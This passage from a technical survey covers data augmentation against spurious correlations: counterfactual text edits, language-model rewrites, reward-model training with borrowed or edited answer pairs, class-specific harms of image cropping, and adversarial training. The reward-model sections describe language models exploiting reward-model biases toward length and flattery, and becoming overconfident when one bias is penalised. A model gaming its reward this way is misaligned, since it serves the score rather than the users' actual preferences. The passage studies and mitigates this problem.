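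To test this on real data, they sorted Kaushik and colleagues' inference edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples. The table shows accuracy on examples that workers created with each type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Changed quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
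| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on word swaps or insertions helped with the same type of edit and hurt on the other types shown. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached five points, but the 14-point loss on negation after training on insertions exceeds that variation. The pattern was weaker on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where training on word swaps improved accuracy on every other type of edit, by almost ten points on changed quantities.

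When Joshi and He included more types of edit but kept the number of examples fixed, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset from other sources. Collecting more edits of the usual kind gave diminishing returns, and beyond about 2,000 examples, ordinary data did better. The effect also depended on the model. Edited data made little difference to BERT on MNLI (60.2% against 59.7%) and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%.

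The edits even strengthened an existing shortcut. Words such as "not" are more common in contradictions, and workers often created contradictions by adding them. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with edited data.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for natural language inference. Edited examples improved performance on other datasets, but no more than the same number of new, unedited examples did. If editing an example takes workers as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for edits.

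These findings don't overturn the results on film reviews. Reviewers usually express their opinion in several places, so a worker has to change many of them to reverse the opinion, while changing one word can reverse an inference. This may be why the edits covered more of the core features in reviews, although neither group tested that explanation.

### Rewrites by language models

One way to address Joshi and He's criticism is to make the edits more varied. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) makes the same criticism of minimal edits and proposes freer rewrites by a language model. Another way is to change the suspected shortcut and keep the label, as is done with images. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, did this for hospital notes, where a classifier can use a caregiver's writing style as a shortcut to the diagnosis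 because certain caregivers tend to see patients with certain conditions.

The ideal augmentation would show how every caregiver would have described every patient. But a language model that imitates a caregiver who treats many patients with high blood pressure may add false readings to the note. Feder and colleagues therefore matched patients with similar medications and laboratory results. For each patient, they took the difference between a matched patient's earlier and later notes, in the numerical form the classifier uses, and added it to the patient's own earlier note. On notes from other hospitals, precision rose by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8.

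They also tested the approach on restaurant reviews, where they could control the shortcut. They selected training reviews so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating. They then had a language model rewrite each review, using matched reviews as examples.

| Training | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, planted shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
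| Extra reviews from a language model | 80% | 62% |
| Matched rewrites | 84% | 75% |

Matched rewrites recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. They also beat reweighting, which breaks the correlation without new text, so the rewriting itself seems to have helped. Unguided generation did worse than no augmentation on both datasets, which suggests that not all added variety helps.

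In simulations with a strong spurious correlation, augmentation still beat the alternatives when the edits moved the spurious feature only about a fifth of the way to its target. The simulated edits left the core feature intact, so the result does not show whether augmentation also tolerates edits that damage it.

Recent results depend heavily on the task and the quality of the edits:

- *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label, then has a language model write examples in which each phrase appears with a different label. This targets known shortcuts, so it gives up the advantage of not having to identify them.
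- In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), rewrites that passed validity checks raised accuracy on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Rewrites from a prompt alone reached 68.7%, and simple word substitutions 64.1%.
- *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested rewrites in several languages. They generally improved robustness on a topic-classification dataset. On inference they reduced it in English, while training on several languages at once improved it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

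### Preference pairs for reward models

Shortcuts also affect reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If chosen answers tend to be longer, the reward model can lower its training loss by giving longer answers higher scores. The language model then learns to write longer answers because they score higher.

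The bias starts with the data. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with people's choices between answers. A longer answer may be more complete, so length isn't purely spurious. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated such features by having a language model exaggerate one at a time while trying to preserve the rest of the answer. Across length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the exaggerated feature correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

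Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, break such correlations without writing any new text. Their method, robust reward model training, borrows answers from other prompts. For each prompt, they take its own two answers and four answers to two other prompts. These six answers form 15 pairs:

- One is the original pair, with its original label.
- Eight combine an answer to the prompt with an off-topic one, and the on-topic answer wins.
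- Six combine two off-topic answers, and the label is a tie.

In the original data, the chosen answer was longer than the rejected one about 60% of the time. In the eight mixed pairs, every kind of answer is equally likely to be on-topic or off-topic, so length doesn't predict the winner. Across all nine pairs with a winner, the longer answer therefore wins only about 51% of the time. The ties add examples in which a difference in length should not matter. The same applies to bold type, stock phrases and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, including features nobody has noticed.

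Liu and colleagues kept only the additional pairs that an ordinary reward model scored inaccurately. Adding these increased the training data from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on difficult conversations but fell by 4 points on reasoning.

Training a language model with the robust reward model instead of the standard one made its answers 29% shorter and raised its win rate against GPT-4 from 41.1% to 43.3%. After adjustment for length, the win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Without the ties, the adjusted rate was still 51.7%, so the mixed pairs accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In another test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was added to 10% of chosen answers. The robust reward model was less likely to select answers that began with it.

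Adding answers borrowed from other prompts doesn't guarantee that the shortcut is gone. In the original pairs, the preferred answer still tends to be longer, so a reward model could learn to check relevance first and use length only when both answers are relevant. Borrowed answers also can't neutralise a cue that depends on the prompt, such as agreement with the user's stated opinion, because the same answer no longer expresses agreement when it is paired with an unrelated prompt.

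### Editing the quality of an answer

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines borrowed prompts with counterfactual edits. In its method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then worsens a good answer or improves a poor one in one of these respects, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. To discourage reliance on other features, Crome also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. The table shows RewardBench accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, all trained from the same preference dataset.

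| Training | Average | Difficult conversations | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

RRM improved results on difficult conversations in both studies, but its effects on safety and reasoning reversed between them. Crome did best overall, mostly because of its safety and reasoning scores, but was slightly worse than RRM on difficult conversations in several other configurations.

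Higher accuracy on safety or reasoning does not necessarily mean that a model relies less on shortcuts, because the edited answers also pass on knowledge from the language model that wrote them. A more direct test used 23 kinds of change that should not affect an answer's quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. Crome beat RRM on 21 of them, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the unaltered benchmark, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Every version of Crome with ties was more robust than one with quality edits alone, so ties seem to matter more here than they did for Liu and colleagues.

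Bharadwaj and colleagues instead targeted their five features directly by fine-tuning existing reward models with added pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and overall RewardBench performance remained stable. Always marking the exaggerated answer as worse could, if overdone, teach a model to penalize lists or long answers even when people find them useful. Labelling equally good versions as ties would avoid this.

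Edited answers can also serve as a test during training. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to remove formatting, padding or stock phrases from the chosen answer. The more this changes the reward model's preference, the less weight the original pair gets in the next update. The edited answers never receive labels, so a bad edit can only give a genuine pair the wrong weight. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a small model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. Guessing would give 50%, so neither model was reliable on these pairs. Measuring sensitivity to the edits only once, before training, lowered the small model's accuracy to 38.5%, because its shortcuts had not yet formed.

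### The biases that remain

Flattery has proved especially persistent. All five reward models tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) favoured answers that agreed with the user, and simple linear corrections did not solve the problem. Written principles may not prevent it either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model judged answers under a constitution that discourages flattery, but a reward model fitted to those judgements rewarded flattery anyway. Augmentation that relies on a language model's judgement could pass on the same bias.

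Reducing one bias can increase another, as with the shortcuts in UrbanCars. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, subtracted a length penalty from the reward while training a small language model. The model's answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The study used a penalty rather than augmentation, but the argument applies to any method that corrects a single feature.

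Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, because training leads the language model to produce different answers. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a move. They recommend optimising language models against the corrected reward and then measuring length, confidence and flattery together. By that standard, RewardBench scores are weak evidence that a bias has been removed. The shorter answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment are better evidence, but only about length.

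### Frequency and purification

The text experiments bear on the claim about correlation but not the one about spatial frequency, which has no direct counterpart in text.

Kaushik and colleagues inspected the weights of a linear classifier, which has one weight per word. "Romantic" lost its weight because it stopped predicting the label, as decorrelation implies. Feature purification doesn't apply here because it concerns small mixtures of many features within a neuron, and this classifier has no such neurons.

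*HARVE* (2026) comes closer to cleaning weights. It uses pairs of good answers and answers that exploit the reward model to find the internal directions associated with the exploits, then removes those directions from the weights that compute the final score. This made eight reward models more robust and worked better than fine-tuning. But it edits the weights without further training, so it doesn't show that augmentation has the same effect. Testing that would require comparing these weights before and after training on augmented pairs.

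## Classes and groups that augmentation harms

Augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, measured this for random crops. They trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each minimum crop size, from the whole picture down to 8% of it. Allowing smaller crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

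A statistical test showed a loss in 4.5% of the 1,000 classes at 95% confidence and in 2.6% at 99%. The second figure is more convincing because testing at 95% confidence can produce false alarms in up to 5% of classes by chance. Two newer architectures had losses in fewer classes at 95% confidence, 0.1% for a ConvNeXt and 1.0% for a vision transformer.

The harm can carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues froze the pretrained networks and trained a new last layer on iNaturalist. Pretraining with crops lowered accuracy on one of iNaturalist's 10,000 classes from 70% to 30%.

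Their explanation is that a crop can remove the object while the label stays the same. When they showed crops to six pretrained networks, some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. But cropping can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay, which doesn't alter any images, also reduced accuracy on some classes.

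### How much of the loss came from ambiguous labels

ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if several would fit. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) therefore repeats the analysis with a second set of labels, in which human annotators approved every label that fits a picture. For each class, it compares accuracy under the strongest cropping with the best accuracy at any strength.

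With the original labels, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy, and earlier studies reported losses of up to 20%. With the multiple labels, 37 classes lost more than 4 points and none lost more than 11. Among the 50 classes with the largest original losses, the average loss fell from 5 points to 1. The barn spider turned out to be a poor example of a harmed class, since its accuracy under the multiple labels was highest with the strongest cropping.

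Ambiguous labels seem to explain most of the reported harm, though the drop from 5 points to 1 probably overstates their role. Kirichenko and colleagues chose those 50 classes for their large losses under the original labels, so some of the losses would probably be smaller in any second measurement. Each class has only 50 validation pictures, so a loss of 4 points means two more misclassified pictures.

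They then examined which classes the networks confused more often as cropping became stronger, leaving out animals because their labels are less reliable. The last column shows how often a picture that fits the first label also fits the second.

| Type of confusion | Share of confusions | Example | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained (similar objects) | 53% | frying pan, wok | 9% |
| Co-occurring (objects often seen together) | 21% | seashore, sandbar | 64% |
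| Ambiguous (nearly the same meaning) | 16% | sunglass, sunglasses | 87% |
| Unrelated | 10% | bath towel, pillow | 0% |

Some confusions are between labels that mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", while others, such as confusing a towel with a pillow, are real mistakes. Confusions between classes that often appear together are the most relevant to shortcuts. For example, academic gowns often appear with mortarboards, the flat caps worn at graduations. A crop from a picture labelled "mortarboard" may show only the gown, so the network learns to associate gowns with that label. Under the strongest cropping, the share of gown pictures that networks labelled "mortarboard" was 18.4 percentage points higher than at the cropping strength where that share was lowest. Cropping can therefore strengthen a spurious correlation already in the data.

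### Why the obvious remedy failed

Balestriero and colleagues tried to protect the affected classes by not cropping their pictures, but accuracy on those classes still fell as they cropped the others more strongly. Kirichenko and colleagues explain this using the example of cars and wheels. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. Cropping cars therefore lowers accuracy on the class "wheel", even if pictures of wheels are not cropped.

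To fix this, they found the classes that networks wrongly predicted more often under strong cropping, such as "car" in this example. For each, they chose the crop strength that minimised the sum of two errors: pictures of the class that the network missed and other pictures it assigned to the class. They then trained new networks with these settings. The table shows accuracy.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 classes |
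|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for all | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild for all | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted for 50 often wrongly predicted classes | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjustment recovered almost half of the accuracy that mild cropping would have recovered, with almost no loss in average accuracy. Adjusting only ten classes raised a vision transformer's accuracy on its affected classes by 3.2 points. These gains may be slightly overstated, because Kirichenko and colleagues appear to have chosen the settings using the same validation pictures they used to measure the gains.

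The result in the third row is especially bad. One likely reason is that cropping only some classes turns cropping into a cue. If the network sees cropped cars but never cropped wheels in training, a close-up becomes evidence for "car".

*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (Angelakis and Rass, 2024) found similar differences between classes on smaller datasets. In pictures of clothing, accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when crops removed 10% of each side's length, and was near zero when they removed 43%. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% with 36% removed. But every training picture was cropped to the same degree while test pictures were whole, so part of the loss may come from the difference in scale. A Swin transformer was more robust than the convolutional networks or behaved differently from them.

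### One alteration, two effects

A cue can be spurious for one class and core for another. Suppose half of a dataset shows cows and camels, and the other half shows lemons and limes. The following table shows how often each cue identifies the right class.

| Cue | Training data | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Ground colour, cows and camels | 90% | 50% |
| Animal shape | 85% | 85% |
| Fruit colour | 95% | 95% |
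| Fruit shape | 65% | 65% |

In Alavi's linear model, a classifier follows the more reliable of two cues, colour and shape. For both animals and fruit, that cue is colour. At new locations, the classifier gets 50% of the animals and 95% of the fruit right, an average of 72.5%. When an augmentation randomises all colours, the classifier has to use shape and gets 85% of the animals and 65% of the fruit right. The average rises to 75%, but accuracy on fruit falls by 30 points. In causal terms, colour is a feature of the domain for animals but of the label for fruit, so randomising it meets Ilse and colleagues' condition only for animals.

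Real colour changes have similar, though smaller, effects. When Kirichenko and colleagues added mild random colour changes to ImageNet images, average accuracy rose by 0.1%, but many classes lost accuracy. The new confusions often involved classes that differ in colour or texture.

The same pattern holds for object position across whole datasets. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that augmentations that move the object generally reduced accuracy on datasets where position was informative and increased it where position mattered less. One flower dataset was an exception, because the model almost failed when trained with these augmentations.

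Generated images can also affect common and rare classes differently. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) tested them on two models that classify facial images. For one model, overall accuracy and average accuracy across classes were highest with different amounts of generated images, although the differences were small compared with the variation between three runs. For the other model, both measures improved together.

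### Bias and variance

Whether an augmentation does more good than harm depends on how it changes two sources of error. Variance is error that comes from the particular training sample drawn, while bias is systematic error that would remain on average over many samples. Augmentation often reduces variance but increases bias.

For example, suppose a regression model has one feature with variance 1 and a true weight of 1. As in the shrinkage formula from the Fourier tests, adding noise of variance N multiplies the estimated weight by s = 1/(1 + N). If the original estimate has variance V, the expected squared error of the new one is

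(1 − s)² + s²·V.

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With little data, V might be 0.5. Noise with N = 0.5 lowers the error from 0.5 to 0.33, but noise with N = 4 raises it to 0.66. With a hundred times as much data, V is 0.005, and even the weaker noise raises the error to 0.11.

In classification, the same bias may be harmless. If the sign of the output determines the class, multiplying every weight by 0.2 doesn't change any decision.

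Lin and colleagues prove more general results for linear models. Augmentation helps in any task if it reduces variance without adding bias. It also helps if it reduces variance more than it adds bias, which they find can happen in classification and in regression with fewer features than examples. In regression with more features than examples, popular augmentations often add a lot of bias.

Random masking shows how this can happen. Suppose an augmentation sets a random half of the inputs to zero and doubles the rest. This adds noise to each input in proportion to its strength. A feature with variance 100 and one with variance 1 both keep half of their weight, whereas Gaussian noise of variance 1 would leave them with 99% and 50%. When there are more features than examples, many models fit the training data perfectly. A preference for strong features can help select a good one, but masking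 weakens that preference.

Unequal shrinkage can also change a classifier's decisions. Randomising colour removes the weight on colour and leaves the weight on shape, which is why the fruit classifier got worse. The theory concerns error averaged over all test examples, so accuracy on one class can fall sharply even when the balance of bias and variance is favourable.

### Removing a feature that helped some groups

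*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a spurious feature can increase error even when the core features fully determine the target. In one of its examples, the target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has core features z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

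Without s, the smallest weights that fit this example give the prediction 2z₁. With s, they give z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The second model's coefficient for z₂ is correct, even though z₂ never varied in training, because s happens to include the term 2z₂. Its coefficient for z₃ is wrong, and further off than the first model's. Removing s therefore helps groups that differ mainly in z₃ and harms groups that differ mainly in z₂.

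Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can increase the error even if the data are balanced, meaning that s and y are independent in both training and test data. In Alavi's model, by contrast, a balanced cue has no weight, but that result assumes unlimited data and cues that are independent within each class.

In one experiment, a small network learned from 1,000 labelled portraits to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the celebrity wore earrings.

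| Group | Share of pictures | With earring input | Without it | Without it, plus self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Removing the earring input raised accuracy for the two groups in which earrings were misleading and lowered it for the two in which they predicted the right answer. The worst group's accuracy rose by 26 points, while average accuracy fell by one. For the last column, the original model labelled 50,000 more portraits, and a model without the earring input was also trained on those labels. This recovered most of the lost average accuracy and kept most of the worst group's gain.

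In a test on toxic comments, removing identity words such as "gay" had a similar effect. Accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments containing "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic ones.

These experiments removed inputs instead of augmenting images, and the earrings were still visible in the portraits. The experiments also used little labelled data. In a related test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew, so the effect may be smaller with large datasets.

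### Adversarial training and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make models rely more on backgrounds. Other results might suggest that it helps models avoid shortcuts, since it purifies weights in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory and shifts models toward low frequencies in Yin and colleagues' tests.

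In linear regression, training against attacks provably penalises large weights, and the type of attack determines how their size is measured. Suppose a core feature equals the target, and a spurious feature also equals it in training. A model can then fit the training data with a weight of 1 on the core feature or 0.5 on each feature.

Under an ℓ₂ attack, which limits the total length of the change, a change of length 0.1 shifts the first model's output by 0.1 but shifts the second's by only 0.07. The second model is more robust because it also uses the spurious feature, so the attacker has to spread the change over two features. Under an ℓ∞ attack, which limits the change to each input separately, both outputs shift by 0.1, so the spurious feature gives no advantage unless its values are larger. If it is three times the core feature, a weight of one third on it alone gives the same output,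 and the attack shifts that output by only 0.03.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten for each type of attack. They used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, and compared accuracy on images with backgrounds from the same class and from random classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, while one trained against strong ℓ₂ attacks lost 18.9%. The table shows how many of the adversarially trained models had a larger drop than ordinary ones.

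| Test | ℓ₂ attacks | ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds, mismatched backgrounds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence that adversarial training makes models rely more on backgrounds is strong for ℓ₂ attacks and weak for ℓ∞ attacks. This fits the theory if the backgrounds are not much stronger than the core features. Lower overall accuracy doesn't seem to explain the greater reliance. On corrupted images, which leave the link between object and background intact, adversarially trained models kept about the same share of their ordinary accuracy as other models. They kept a smaller share than other models on ObjectNet, which breaks that link, but its photographs also have unusual viewpoints, which may account for some of the difference.

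A shortcut can protect a network against adversarial attacks. Moayeri and colleagues added a slight colour shift to CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the more reliably the colour predicted the class, the more accurate networks were under attack. The test pictures had the same correlation between colour and class, so this robustness would disappear if the colours changed.

These results contradict the idea that purified or low-frequency features are necessarily less spurious. A green pasture is mostly low-frequency and hard to alter with a small perturbation, so adversarial training should do little to stop a model from relying on it. But Moayeri and colleagues did not measure how pure the weights were or which frequencies the models used, so they did not test either explanation directly.

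More recent work has not overturned the finding. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) starts from the conclusion that adversarial training can reduce robustness when the data change. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) instead trained models on images altered so that a classifier would assign them to another class, and used that class as the label. Models trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations focused heavily on backgrounds, while those trained on more realistic alterations focused more on the animals and did better on Waterbirds than models with standard training.
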